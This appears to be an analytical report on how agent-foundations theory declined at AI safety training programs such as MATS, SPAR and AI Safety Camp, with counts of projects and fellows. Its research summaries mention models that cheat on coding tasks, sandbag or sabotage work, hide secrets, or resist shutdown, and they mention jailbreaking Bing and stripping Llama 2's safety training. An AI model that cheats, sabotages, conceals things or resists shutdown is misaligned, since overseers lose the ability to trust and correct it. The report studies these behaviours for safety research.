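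The six Agency mentors in Winter 2025 were mostly not theorists. Alex Turner and Alex Cloud had recently developed gradient routing, a way to train a network so that it keeps particular abilities in particular parts. Andreea Bobu and Andi Peng studied how machines learn what people want, and Max Kleiman-Weiner built computational models of social and moral reasoning. Only Michael Cohen, who had written mathematical arguments about how very capable reward-seeking agents would behave, is a plausible agent foundations mentor, and even this is doubtful because the work concerned only agents trained by reinforcement learning. Counting every Agency mentor as an agent foundations mentor would therefore give six when there was at most one. However, MATS put the cohort at around 40 mentors, so about six people are missing from the list.

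The posters from Summer 2025 allow a closer check, because MATS published a short abstract of each. Five of the nine Agency posters present mainly formal work:

- Su Lee proposed mathematical foundations for a theory of agency that would apply at every scale, and studied how agents cooperate.
- Sandy Tanwisuth worked on simplified descriptions of a decision. These usually discard how strongly the best action beats the alternatives. Tanwisuth's version keeps that margin, so a system can decline to act when it is small.
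- Tom Ringstrom worked on planning. Learning agents commonly store the expected value of each action, which commits them to maximizing expected value. Ringstrom had them store predictions about the results of their plans, to which a designer could apply a different decision rule.
- Manfred Diaz modeled the errors that arise when a designer's immediate preferences conflict with the designer's long-term ones.
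- Charlie Westphal used information theory to study how well simple neural networks generalize.

Lee and Tanwisuth clearly meet the strict rule, and Ringstrom may. Westphal studied neural networks and Diaz studied a particular training method, so they belong only in the broad count. Each of the five posters had a single author, so two or three of the 98 fellows worked on agent foundations, and five did formal work under the Agency label.

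The other four posters report or propose experiments on language models. Daniel Zhu found that groups of coding agents could produce less ethical solutions than single agents, with similar business value. Joie Zhang studied how stronger models exploit weaker ones in negotiations, and Elyas Obbad tried to make models' safety training less brittle. Tim Chan's project best shows why projects can't be sorted into theory and experiment by subject. Its subject was acausal interactions, an idea from decision theory in which agents that cannot communicate still affect one another's choices because each can predict the other. Chan studied it by testing how well isolated language models predict each other.

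Labels also changed with no visible change in the research. Turner was an Agency mentor in Winter 2025, but all three posters by Turner's fellows the next summer were listed under oversight and control. Ngo's subject did change. MATS recruited Ngo for strategy and governance in 2022, but in 2025 Ngo supervised the only two posters that were clearly about agent foundations.

By July 2025, MATS had confirmed 46 mentors for Winter 2026, none of whom was clearly an agent foundations mentor. Ngo was not among them, but *Apply to MATS 9.0*, the later call for the same cohort, lists Ngo as a mentor. Anyone relying on the early list would therefore have missed the program's main theorist of agency, as with Kosoy two years earlier.

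That cohort produced six Agency posters, and MATS describes five of the projects. One found that an agent can get stuck in stable patterns of distrust between its earlier and later selves that leave it worse off. The button-pressing agent in Demski and colleagues' paper has a similar problem. A second derived lower bounds on what a system must know about the world before anyone can guarantee its safety. The first two projects clearly meet the strict rule. A third, which is conceptual work about one possible design, argued that a brain-like AI could be misaligned even with the right basic drives. Of the remaining two, one developed a geometric way to compare sequences of computations, and the other used a type of graph to detect contradictions in language models' reasoning.

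The Agency category shrank from nine posters to six between these cohorts, while the posters that clearly meet the strict rule stayed at two.

### "Theory" became a track in 2026

By March 2026, MATS was dividing its program partly by method, into empirical work, theory and several kinds of policy research. MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists seven tracks: Empirical, Theory, Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Biosecurity, and Founding & Field-Building. Biosecurity and Founding & Field-Building were new. Interpretability, evaluations, and oversight and control no longer had their own tracks, so the series of category shares ends with Winter 2026.

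The tracks and the streams within them differ in size, so theory, one of seven tracks, did not necessarily have a seventh of the fellows. For example, one stream that autumn pooled all the mentors from Anthropic under a single application.

In May 2026 MATS listed seven distinct streams on the Theory track. One of them, Demski's, was labeled agent foundations, and it had also been part of the summer program. Applicants to Demski's stream must be able to read and write proofs and know some probability and expected utility theory. The case for the stream is that a safety technique is only as good as the argument that it is safe, and that past behavior is weak evidence for such an argument when the system is intelligent. An intelligent agent can break a pattern that has held in every test, and may do so deliberately.

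Two of the other six streams, ARC's on explaining neural networks and one on singular learning theory, were also mainly mathematical. The rest covered interpretability, security, the moral status of AI, and human collective reasoning. Sharkey's interpretability stream shows how much the new label depended on MATS's choice of categories. MATS had listed Sharkey under interpretability in Winter 2025, and the 2026 stream was still about reverse-engineering neural networks. If MATS had introduced the Theory track a year earlier, it might have reported more theorists even if it had not recruited more of them.

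By November 22, MATS listed eight streams, of which only Demski's, ARC's and the one on moral status had been listed in May. The page still gave the dates of the autumn program, but MATS was also recruiting for January 2027, so some of the streams may belong to the January cohort.

The new list was more theoretical than the old one. One new stream, on multi-agent theories of intelligence, aims to describe agents that model, threaten or merge with one another. It meets the strict rule, which brings the strict count to two of eight. Another studies how an AI system could prove that its output is correct, using tools from complexity theory, and often pairs a theorem with an experiment on a very small model. A third builds simplified mathematical models of problems such as emergent misalignment and reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how its trainers score it. A fourth starts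 from the finding that networks trained to predict text represent probabilities over hidden states of the world as geometric patterns in their internal activity. The last aims to make AI better at conceptual questions that have no clear right answer.

Six of the eight streams are mainly mathematical or theoretical, compared with three of seven in May. But more of the six concern the theory of trained networks than agent foundations. In the streams on reward hacking and belief geometry, and in ARC's stream, researchers start with neural networks and try to explain them. In Winter 2022, the clear agent foundations mentors mostly started with an idealized agent or a question about agents of every kind. A newcomer who wants to do mathematics at MATS therefore still has several choices, but most now involve learning how neural networks work.

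Measuring output at the end of a cohort would probably understate the Theory track's productivity. MATS expects theoretical work to take longer than experiments, and it expects many fellows to keep refining their results after the program.

### What happened to the word "theory" in the name

In 2022, MATS stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, so the name described people who studied alignment theory. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, used the same name, with "ML" spelled out as "Machine Learning", when it recommended about $1.5 million in grants for the third cohort. The program still used this name in its call for applicants in summer 2023.

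By the time the program reported on that summer, it had dropped SERI from its name and become ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. The ampersand made theory a separate subject from alignment. This better described a program in which most fellows did experiments, though MATS may not have added the ampersand for that reason. The new name was still in use in November 2025.

Before March 2026, MATS's descriptions of its fields matched the mix of streams more closely than its name did. It listed alignment, interpretability and governance in November 2024, and alignment, governance and security after summer 2025. In March 2026 it called itself just the MATS Program and listed its fields as "AI alignment, transparency, and security", which fits its present name, Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security.

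Theory declined at MATS before the program dropped the word "Theory" from its name. The number of clear agent foundations mentors had fallen from four to one by early 2024, and the Winter 2025 list had none. The name changed between November 2025 and March 2026. By then MATS was using Theory as the name of a track, and Demski's stream began that summer.

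## What did the empirical fellows study, and when did model personas become a subject?

Most empirical fellows at MATS tested what models do, tried to catch them misbehaving, or looked inside the network for the cause of a behavior. Personas, the stable characters that models display, were a conceptual interest in 2022–23 and had become a subject for experiments by summer 2025, though only three or four of that summer's 63 posters outside security were about them.

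### Simulators came before personas

In September 2022 a researcher who writes as Janus published *Simulators*, an essay on language models that had learned only to predict text. The essay argued that such a model simulates characters without being any of them, so it is neither an agent that pursues goals nor an oracle that answers questions. Safety researchers had long imagined advanced AI as one or the other. In *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, Janus gives the example of a simulated Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety writer. If the next scene leaves Yudkowsky out, the character ends but the model keeps producing text. On this view, asking a model whether it would resist being shut down may reveal only what kind of character the question calls up.

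Before Janus became a mentor, Quentin Feuillade-Montixi did most of the research for a related series of forum posts, *Large Language Model Psychology*, in the winter 2022–23 cohort, with Nicholas Kees Dupuis as a mentor. The idea was to study models through their behavior, as psychologists study people and animals. Suppose a prompt about an emergency gets a model to explain how to hotwire a car. A researcher can rerun the conversation with a different location, less panic or fewer words until it is clear which part mattered. Nobody can rerun an animal from the same moment. Feuillade-Montixi wanted to draw attention to the approach and did not claim to be laying rigorous foundations. Others in the cohort joined group sessions in the office to jailbreak Bing's chatbot, that is, to talk it out of its restrictions (MATS, 2023).

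Janus and Dupuis ran streams in the summer of 2023, the year they published their essay *Cyborgism* (Kees and Janus, 2023). Janus described one of the streams as measuring something that many users of text predictors had noticed, collecting anecdotes about it and speculating about the mechanism. In one of Janus's own tests, an early version of GPT-4 received comments by two people and assigned about 92 percent probability to the right author for one and 6 percent for the other. Another researcher, Jacob Pfau, objected that the first author was an easy case because they had more than 11,000 comments on the same forum. Tests like this are quick and sometimes striking, but the result depends heavily on the example.

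Neither mentor is an author of any of the 18 papers MATS lists for the cohort. This is only weak evidence that their fellows produced little, because the list is incomplete and work on simulators tended to appear as forum posts. The list omits a paper on steering Llama 2 by a fellow in Evan Hubinger's stream, though MATS notes elsewhere that the paper won an award at a major conference. Still, the streams' clearest legacy is a way of thinking about models. Janus later judged that *Simulators* mostly made obvious points but gave people words for them.

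Feuillade-Montixi later did more conventional testing. According to MATS's *Quentin Feuillade-Montixi*, this included evaluating GPT-4 for METR, an AI testing organization, before the model's release, and building an automated tool that provokes unwanted behavior from models.

### What took up most of the places

Other empirical fellows' papers from summer 2023 covered debate between models, safety training and small networks. In one project, two language models argued for different answers to a question, and a judge without the information needed to answer it had to choose. Weaker models acting as judges chose correctly 76 percent of the time and human judges 88 percent, compared with 48 and 60 percent for simple baselines. Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat for less than $200, and the largest version then refused only about 1 percent of requests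 on two tests of refusal. Other fellows studied small networks, and one project traced how a model learns to continue common German phrases.

By summer 2025 the projects had changed along with the models. Many models now wrote out their reasoning before they answered, and companies were using them as coding agents. Six of the posters MATS lists were about whether this written reasoning can be trusted or monitored. At least seven were about models that sabotage their work or deliberately underperform. Srikar Appalaraju built a set of coding tasks on which leading models cheated 30 to 80 percent of the time.

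In many of the projects, fellows first gave a model the flaw they wanted to study. Bartosz Cywiński trained three models to keep a secret and then tested which methods could uncover it. Knowing the secret let Cywiński check whether a method had worked. Researchers call a model with a deliberate flaw a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists study.

Ariana Azarbal and Victor Gillioz, in Alex Turner's stream, tested a counterintuitive way to make a model cheat less. They had a model produce answers under an ordinary prompt, then replaced that prompt with one that encouraged cheating before training on the answers. The trained model cheated less under both prompts. A plausible explanation is that the model learns to associate any cheating in the answers with a prompt that encourages it, and so cheats less without such a prompt.

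Newcomers in these streams learned to measure worrying behavior in models, which often meant first finding or building a setting where it occurred.

### Christina Lu's map of characters

For her project in summer 2025, Christina Lu studied what kind of character the helpful assistant is. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues prompted three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost and hive. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, for 1,200 answers in all. Another model judged whether the answers were in character. The researchers averaged the network's internal activity over the answers that passed, which gave them a vector, or list of numbers, for each role.

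They then looked for the directions along which these vectors varied most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70 percent of the variation. Along the most important direction, the roles fell in almost the same order in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Bards and ghosts were toward one end, and consultants and reviewers were toward the other. The default assistant was very close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activity of the default assistant minus the average across the roles, which gives nearly the same direction.

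To find out where the axis comes from, the researchers used versions of Gemma and Llama trained only to predict text. When they pushed the models' activity toward the assistant end of the axis, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and less often mentioned a religious purpose. Assistant training therefore seems to build on helpful human characters that the model had already learned from text, much as simulator theory would suggest.

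The axis also helps explain why chatbots sometimes behave strangely in long conversations. Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations in each of four fields, with other models playing the users. Coding and writing kept the models close to the assistant end of the axis, but conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with the nature of AI moved them away from it. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis.

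Models further from the assistant's end gave more harmful answers, though the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Models playing angels and demons were about equally far away, but the demons gave more harmful answers. So distance shows that a model has left its usual character, but not which character has replaced it.

The proposed remedy, activation capping, sets a floor on how far a model can move. If h is the activity of a layer of the network, v is the axis and τ is the floor, the rule is

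h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

The term ⟨h, v⟩ measures how assistant-like the activity is. If it is below τ, the rule adds back the shortfall; otherwise the minimum is zero and nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, the rule cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent on prompts that assign the model a malicious role, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the improvement could be somewhat smaller on new prompts. They also replayed conversations in which a model had encouraged a user's delusions or isolation, and the capped model responded more safely.

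None of the three models was among the most capable of its time, and none used step-by-step reasoning. The users were simulated, and the list of roles was incomplete. Lu and colleagues also doubt that a single straight line captures everything about the assistant. In ordinary conversations, the main directions of their map explained only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in the models' activity, though much of that variation presumably reflects the topic and wording.

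### How a narrow lesson becomes a trait

Anna Soligo and Ed Turner, in Neel Nanda's stream, studied why emergent misalignment happens. A model trained on bad car maintenance advice could learn only to give bad advice about cars, or it could become malicious in general. They found evidence that models learn the general behavior because it is more stable and efficient for the network, even though the narrow one sounds simpler. They also used interpretability methods to control the harmful behavior.

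Research on personas suggests a possible reason why narrow training can have broad effects. If the network already contains a malicious character, training may only have to bring it out, whereas it would have to create one that is malicious only about cars. Wang and colleagues found features for unsavory characters, which fits this account. But a full explanation would also let researchers predict, before training, which examples will have broad effects.

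Lu's method changes a network's activity while it runs, whereas Constanza Fierro, in Fabien Roger's stream, changed a network's weights, the parameters that training adjusts. The difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning is also a direction, which a researcher can add to a model's weights or subtract from them. By fine-tuning models on different personalities, Fierro found directions that reduced traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Fierro also used changes in weights to monitor for harmful shifts in behavior. Fine-tuning for one trait can change others, as emergent misalignment shows, so a direction named for one trait may also include changes to others.

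In *Owain Evans*, Evans describes a finding that traits can also pass from one model to another through training data made up only of numbers. A developer who reads the data would see nothing wrong with it.

In Winter 2026, MATS reported more work on the geometry of personas and a project that found single "preference vectors" that control a model's choices. These vectors show that researchers can change what a model chooses, but to show that it has preferences in a stronger sense, they would also need to find that its choices stay consistent across situations without steering.

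### How many projects were about personas?

This count includes projects whose title or description makes a model's character, self-concept, traits or preferences the main subject. It excludes projects on a single kind of misbehavior, such as sabotage. Besides Lu's and Fierro's, one other project from Summer 2025 clearly qualifies. In it, Benjamin Sturgeon looked for a model's concept of itself and used it to change how often the model referred to itself. It is unclear whether Soligo and Turner's project qualifies, because it concerns how misbehavior spreads and its description does not mention personas.

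| Project | Cohort | MATS category | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu: map of personas | Summer 2025 | Interpretability | Yes |
| Sturgeon: concept of self | Summer 2025 | Evaluations | Yes |
| Fierro: traits in weights | Summer 2025 | Oversight & Control | Yes |
| Soligo and Turner: emergent misalignment | Summer 2025 | Interpretability | Doubtful |
| Geometry of personas | Winter 2026 | Interpretability | Yes |
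| Preference vectors | Winter 2026 | Interpretability | Yes |

That makes three or four of the 63 posters in Summer 2025 (5 or 6 percent), by three to five of the 98 fellows. The Winter 2026 count is at least two of 54, and there may be more because MATS describes only some of the posters. The Summer 2025 count would rise by at least four if it included studies of what models know about themselves or how they judge their own work. These include one project on training models to introspect and two on whether models notice that they are being tested.

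MATS put three of the five clear cases across both cohorts under interpretability and one under evaluations. Including Soligo and Turner brings the interpretability count to four of six. Most of these researchers looked for personas inside the network, so anyone who searched only the evaluations category for research on model behavior would miss most of the work on personas.

Research on personas also probably did not push agent foundations out of MATS. In Summer 2025 the two subjects had about the same number of fellows, and research on monitoring, sabotage and written reasoning had far more than either.

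### What remains when the models are obsolete?

Empirical projects often test general ideas but rarely include proofs. Of the 18 papers from summer 2023, only one mentions a proof in its summary. In that paper, Jacek Karwowski and colleagues studied Goodhart's law, which says that optimizing too hard for an imperfect measure of success eventually makes true performance worse. They explained the effect geometrically for a standard model of decision-making and derived a rule for when to stop training that provably avoids the decline.

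The mathematics in Lu's project is standard, and there is no theorem. Its theoretical content is the hypothesis that language models organize characters along a few directions, and that assistant training moves a model toward one region of this space without fixing it there. The best layers to cap in Qwen 3 were 46 to 53, a detail that will stop mattering once Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 are obsolete, but researchers can use the published code to look for the axis in later models. If they fail to find it in a model trained to reason, that would show that the pattern depends on how companies trained the earlier models.

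In 2026 Anthropic surveyed the evidence for what it calls the persona selection model, the theory that a language model learns many characters from text and that later training selects and refines one of them. The company leaves open whether this assistant character accounts for all of the model's goal-directed behavior. If other parts of the network also drive that behavior, a stable persona would give less assurance that the model will behave safely.

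Nathan Delisle's *Does Claude Sabotage Code?*, from Summer 2025, is at the other extreme. Delisle asked whether earlier findings of harmful behavior by AI agents also held when Anthropic's Claude wrote code, including in more natural settings. The answer matters to people who use the versions tested, but it is weak evidence about later ones. The test and a baseline for comparison would remain useful, though the test would lose value if later models learned to recognize it.

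Research on one model can still lead to something general if it finds a mechanism. In summer 2023 Callum McDougall and Cody Rushing studied a single component of GPT-2 Small, a model then four years old. When earlier parts of the network predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this component makes the word less likely. They could explain about 77 percent of what it does. The mechanism also accounted for some of the network's "self-repair", in which later components compensate when researchers disable an earlier one. Rushing and Nanda then found self-repair in several other model families, though it was often incomplete. Researchers who disable part of a network to learn what it does therefore have to allow for other parts compensating.

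## Did other training programs move the same way?

By 2026 the other large programs offered little or no agent foundations, but only AI Safety Camp had clearly cut back. The camp, an online program in which small teams form around proposed projects, had two to four agent foundations projects in 2024 and at most one in 2026. SPAR, a part-time program for aspiring researchers, had none in its earliest published project list, from 2023. The fellowships at Anthropic and at Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, pay far better than SPAR or AI Safety Camp and ask their technical fellows for empirical work.

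### SPAR began without agent foundations

A student group at UC Berkeley launched its Supervised Program for Alignment Research in spring 2023, borrowing the name and much of the format from a group at Stanford. The organizers asked AI safety researchers near San Francisco for projects. *Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) at UC Berkeley* (2023) lists 11 projects and 12 supervisors. The supervisors accepted 38 of the 96 applicants. The organizers recall in the same write-up that most projects required strong experience with deep learning or reinforcement learning.

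None of the 11 clearly meets the strict rule. Erik Jenner's review of the literature on abstractions of computations meets the broad rule because it is conceptual. Two others might also meet it, one on how reinforcement learning agents could evade a learned willingness to shut down and one on working out the goals of several agents who act at the same time. Most of the rest concerned neural networks. For example, two teams looked inside language models for signs of whether the model treats a statement as true.

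That autumn SPAR became a joint program of groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford. Sett reports in *SPAR seeks advisors and students for AI safety projects* that the first wave had 18 projects, "predominantly in alignment research", and that the organizers especially wanted more governance and engineering in the second.

SPAR's spring 2026 round had 137 projects, about 50 percent more than the round before, according to *SPAR Spring 2026*. Eight were theoretical or close to it.

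| Project | Mentors | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define "agentic" preferences | Joar Skalse | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning with infra-Bayesian beliefs | Paul Rapoport | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Optimize a reward that may be wrong | Joar Skalse | No | Yes |
| Prove safety properties of guardrail models | Pascal Berrang, Luca Arnaboldi | No | Yes |
| Prove that two models are identical without revealing them | Pascal Berrang | No | Doubtful |
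| Gap between an agent's beliefs and its actions | Mario Giulianelli, Raghu Arghal | No | Doubtful |
| How AI systems might simplify their own values | Tim Hua | No | Doubtful |
| Automate conceptual reasoning | Fin Moorhouse | No | Doubtful |

Skalse wants a mathematical definition of how "agentic" a reward function is. A reward function states a goal formally, so the definition would apply to any learner that pursues one, whatever its design. Skalse's other project is to find ways to optimize a reward that leaves out some of what people care about while still guaranteeing something about the result.

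Rapoport's project is harder to classify because it studies agent foundations by building software. The aim is a learning agent that uses infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's theory of probability, and finds the best policy in problems like Newcomb's. In that problem, a reliable predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller prize in a second box untouched. Ordinary learning methods assume that the world responds to the agent's actions, but in Newcomb's problem it responds to a prediction of them, and an agent that ignores this can keep choosing badly.

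The strict count is one or two of 137 projects (about 1 percent), and the broad count is three to eight (2 to 6 percent). About 50 projects cover governance, biosecurity and other nontechnical or neighboring subjects, but leaving them out raises the strict share only to 1 or 2 percent. SPAR added biosecurity that round, with 13 projects.

Labels are even less help at SPAR than at MATS. SPAR has no tag for agent foundations. The nearest, "Philosophy of AI", is on eight projects, including one on a constitutional right to untampered AI agents and another on the probability that AI systems are conscious. SPAR also uses its mechanistic interpretability tag for a project on how language models represent beliefs about hidden states of the world, though MATS put a stream on the same finding in its Theory track.

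SPAR went from no agent foundations projects to one or two, so it did not abandon the subject, but almost none of the program's growth went to it. The broad share appears to have fallen from somewhere between 9 and 27 percent, but the first round was so small that a single project made up 9 percent of it.

### Where the older theory groups put their mentors

MIRI has a history in foundational research, but none of the eight projects its staff offered newcomers on SPAR's 2026 list was on agent foundations. That count includes projects from researchers at AI Impacts, which MIRI houses. Aaron Scher, who works on technical governance, proposed four of the eight. Three of his were about how countries could check that others were keeping an agreement to limit AI, for instance by capping the bandwidth between groups of chips, and the fourth was open to any idea close to his team's work. Other MIRI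 projects covered race dynamics between AI companies and a survey of expert forecasts.

Mentors from the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose research in 2022 included game theory and decision theory, took part in six projects, all of which involve training or testing language models. Niels Warncke planned to fine-tune models to be cautious, risk-seeking, sycophantic or radically honest, and see which other traits changed too. Finding that traits change together as they do in recognizable human characters would support the persona explanation of emergent misalignment. If they instead changed in ways that make no sense to people, developers would find it much harder to foresee the effects of fine-tuning.

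MIRI mentors took part in SPAR in 2026, but they offered no projects like MIRI's old papers on decision theory. SPAR is a part-time program, though, and MIRI may keep its theoretical work for other settings.

Researchers later turned some theoretical questions into experiments. Christos Ziakas and Elliott Thornley proposed a benchmark of whether language models let people shut them down across a wide range of scenarios, including some where the model's goal is implicit. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna had used proofs to study a similar question at MATS. Unlike their proofs, the benchmark can show that an actual model resists shutdown, but a model that passes every scenario may still resist in one the benchmark doesn't include.

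### AI Safety Camp lost most of its theory projects

AI Safety Camp is easier for theorists to enter than MATS because it does not require them to be established mentors. According to *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp*, anyone with an idea and some research experience can propose a project. If the organizers accept it, the project lead reviews applications and picks the team. Members then work online for at least 10 hours a week over three months.

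| Program and round | Projects | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR, spring 2023 | 11 | 0 | 1–3 |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | 137 | 1–2 | 3–8 |
| AI Safety Camp 2024 | 29 | 2–4 | 3–5 |
| AI Safety Camp 2025 | 32 | 2–4 | 5–7 |
| AI Safety Camp 2026 | 27 | 0–1 | 2–4 |

*AISC 2024* (Nicky Pochinkov, 2023) lists four of its 29 projects under the heading Agent Foundations. Alex Altair, who led one of them, hoped to prove that a system that reliably reaches its goal in many environments must contain something like an agent, with a model of the world and a way of making plans. Such a theorem would let people infer part of a system's internal structure from its performance. Sahil, another lead, proposed a more philosophical study of "mind-like entities in general". Both projects meet the strict rule.

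The other two are doubtful because much of the work was programming. Johannes Mayer wanted to write an intelligent system as an explicit program, like a sorting algorithm, instead of training a network that nobody understands. Paul Bricman wanted software that could detect agents in a raw stream of data with no hint of what they would look like.

Jobst Heitzig's project that year was listed under a different heading but also dealt with how to design an agent of any kind. Heitzig's agents try to keep results within limits instead of maximizing something. An AI butler, for example, might have to make 100 to 150 milliliters of tea at 70 to 80°C within ten minutes, for at most a dollar, with a 95 percent chance of success. Once it has met these conditions, it has no reason to do more, whereas a maximizer could always make success slightly more certain. The team was to state hypotheses about the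 agents' behavior and try to prove or refute them, but also to build and simulate the agents, so the project is a doubtful case for the broad rule.

*AI Safety Camp 10* (2024) lists three projects under Agent Foundations for 2025. Demski led one on trust between an agent and its successor, and Johannes Mayer returned to lead another. Matthias Mayer led the third, which extended a mathematical framework that Scott Garrabrant had introduced. Researchers often draw cause and effect as a graph and use it to work out which variables are independent of each other. The usual rule for this works poorly when some variables are exact functions of others, and the framework replaces it with a definition that covers these cases too. A fourth project belongs among the doubtful ones despite its heading, "Evaluate risks from AI", because its lead, Remmelt Ellen, wanted a mathematical proof that nobody could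 control a fully autonomous learning machine well enough to keep it safe.

Nearly all of this work had disappeared by the next camp, *AI Safety Camp 11* (2025), where only Heitzig's project, out of 27, came close to meeting the strict rule. Heitzig now proposed agents that gently increase the total power of humans, measured by how many goals people would be able to reach. Such an agent would not need to know what people want, and it would have a reason not to take power for itself. The project again combined theory with software.

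Sahil also returned, with a project on why language models do very well at some tasks and make absurd mistakes at others. Its co-leads included Abram, apparently Abram Demski. The work is conceptual, but it is about a particular kind of AI system and no longer about minds in general. According to Groundless, a group that ran three tracks with the camp, the project's claim is that AI will keep struggling to have "integrity".

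Some of the places that theory lost at the camp seem to have gone to activism rather than experiments. In 2025, five of 32 projects were under the heading "Stop/Pause AI". In 2026, at least seven of 27 were about campaigning or public pressure, including a video channel on the risk of losing control of AI and an effort to bring together people who object to AI for different reasons. At MATS, governance similarly took some of the room that theory might have had.

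The organizers probably had some interest in theory. Robert Kralisch, who coordinated the conceptual and technical projects for the 2026 camp, had done agent foundations research, according to Manifund's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*. A shortage of people who wanted to lead agent foundations projects is at least as plausible an explanation for the low count, and with numbers this small, even a slight shortage could account for it. If Altair and Demski had each led a project in 2026, the strict count would have been two or three.

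Callum McDougall, a newcomer on an earlier team, left agent foundations but stayed in AI safety. Remmelt's *AI Safety Camp* lists a post by McDougall and two colleagues, from about the time of the 2022 camp, that introduces a project on selection theorems for modularity. Wentworth was looking for results of this kind. By summer 2023, McDougall was working on interpretability at MATS.

### The best-paid places are empirical

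| Program | Length | Time | Pay for participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 3 months | 5–20 hours a week, remote | — |
| AI Safety Camp | 3 months | At least 10 hours a week, remote | About $1,000 in all, if they need it |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Full time, Berkeley or London | $3,850 a week |
| Astra | 5 months | In person, Berkeley | $8,400 a month |

Anthropic says that its fellows will mostly work on "an empirical project aligned with our research priorities" and should aim to produce something public, such as a paper. More than 80 percent of fellows in previous cohorts produced a paper. Applicants do not need a PhD, published papers or earlier experience in machine learning. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today*, written for students who might apply for January 2027, lists strong Python as the main technical requirement.

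These terms are open to beginners, whereas Kosoy's stream at MATS demands difficult original theorems. They still exclude people who are good at proofs but program badly. Four months is also short for theory, and a program that hopes for a paper from nearly everyone has good reason to prefer projects that will have a result by the end, even a negative one.

Anthropic has widened its fellowship program without adding theory. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* now lists five workstreams: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and one on economics, society and policy. Machine learning systems and reinforcement learning are ordinary specialties of an AI company.

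Constellation invited applications to two streams of its Astra fellowship for the cohort that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* offers "machine learning research in core technical safety topics", such as alignment, control, evaluations and oversight. *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* calls for strong familiarity with catastrophic risks from AI. A machine learning engineer might fit the first stream and a philosopher the second, but a mathematician who studies idealized agents has no obvious place in either.

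Fellows can still hear about theory in conversation, though that is different from months of supervision. Martin Soto, a former fellow who went on to the UK AI Security Institute, recalls in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* that conversations there ranged "from theoretical alignment to frontier governance".

Both fellowships also budget for experiments. Anthropic provides about $15,000 a month per fellow for computing, according to University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, and the listing *Astra Fellowship* gives the same figure for Constellation. Over four months that comes to about $60,000, nearly as much as Anthropic pays the fellow. Someone working on the tiling problem could use very little of it.

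AI Safety Camp pays far less. The *Funding case* for the 2026 camp planned stipends of $1,500 for each lead and $1,000 for each team member, but only for those who said the money would help. An Anthropic fellow earns that in two days. Someone who joined Altair's team in 2024 or Demski's in 2025 gave up evenings and weekends to learn a subject that the better-funded programs did not teach.

The camp's finances are precarious. The 2024 edition had two staff and a record 159 participants. After it ended, the organizers wrote in *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* that they had raised just enough to pay themselves for one more edition. They have since run two more and tried to raise money for a twelfth. Of the programs compared here, the camp had the largest share of agent foundations projects in 2024 and 2025, but it was also the least certain to run again the next year.

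### Former fellows pass on what they learned

Training programs supply one another with mentors, which helps the kinds of research that are already common to spread. The Berkeley students who set up SPAR planned to have graduate students and some MATS scholars mentor undergraduates. They thought these people would mentor well, and that MATS's own bar for mentors was too high for most people. Four of SPAR's 11 projects in 2023 had a supervisor from MATS.

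In 2026, 16 of SPAR's 137 projects had at least one mentor who listed MATS or the Anthropic Fellows program as an affiliation. Two of these mentors, Azarbal and Gillioz, were MATS fellows in summer 2025, when they tested a technique for making models cheat less. By spring 2026, each was helping to supervise newcomers on that technique or a closely related one.

Of the 16 projects, only Hua's, on how AI systems might simplify their own values, might count as theoretical, though this is doubtful. That is roughly as expected, since few MATS fellows and no technical Anthropic fellows had trained in theory. But an early imbalance can grow without anyone deciding that it should, because a program with many empirical fellows produces many people who can offer empirical projects a year later.

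Agent foundations also turns mentees into mentors, but on a much smaller scale because fewer people start in it. Rapoport, one of Demski's four mentees in 2025, was offering SPAR mentees his own project by spring 2026, on a different theorist's ideas. One in four is a good rate, but the sample is too small for it to be statistically meaningful.

### How many theory places were there?

The best comparison from these lists is between two periods of about a year, summer 2023 to spring 2024 and summer 2025 to spring 2026. Each period includes two MATS cohorts and one AI Safety Camp. The table applies the strict rule.

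| Program | Summer 2023 to spring 2024 | Summer 2025 to spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 11–20 of 123 places | 4–7 of 185 |
| AI Safety Camp | 3–12 of 159 | 0–4 of about 100–150 |
| SPAR | No list by subject | 2–7 of about 270–470 |
| Total | 14–32 | 6–18 |

Only some of these numbers are direct counts. For the earlier MATS cohorts, the estimate is the number of agent foundations mentors times the average number of fellows per mentor. For later cohorts, it is the number of research posters, counting one fellow per poster. The 2024 camp figure is based on the team sizes that leads said they wanted, which ranged from one to four people. The 2026 figure is based on about four people per project, because the organizers expected to support at least 150 people on 40 projects, though they listed only 27 projects. The low end of SPAR's range is based on two mentees per project, and the high end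 on 3.5, its 2023 average.

By these estimates, theory's share of places at MATS and the camp together fell from between 5 and 11 percent in the earlier period to between 1 and 4 percent in the later one. Including SPAR's hundreds of mostly empirical places lowers the later figure to between 1 and 3 percent. The Anthropic and Astra fellowships would lower it further, because they add technical places but none for agent foundations.

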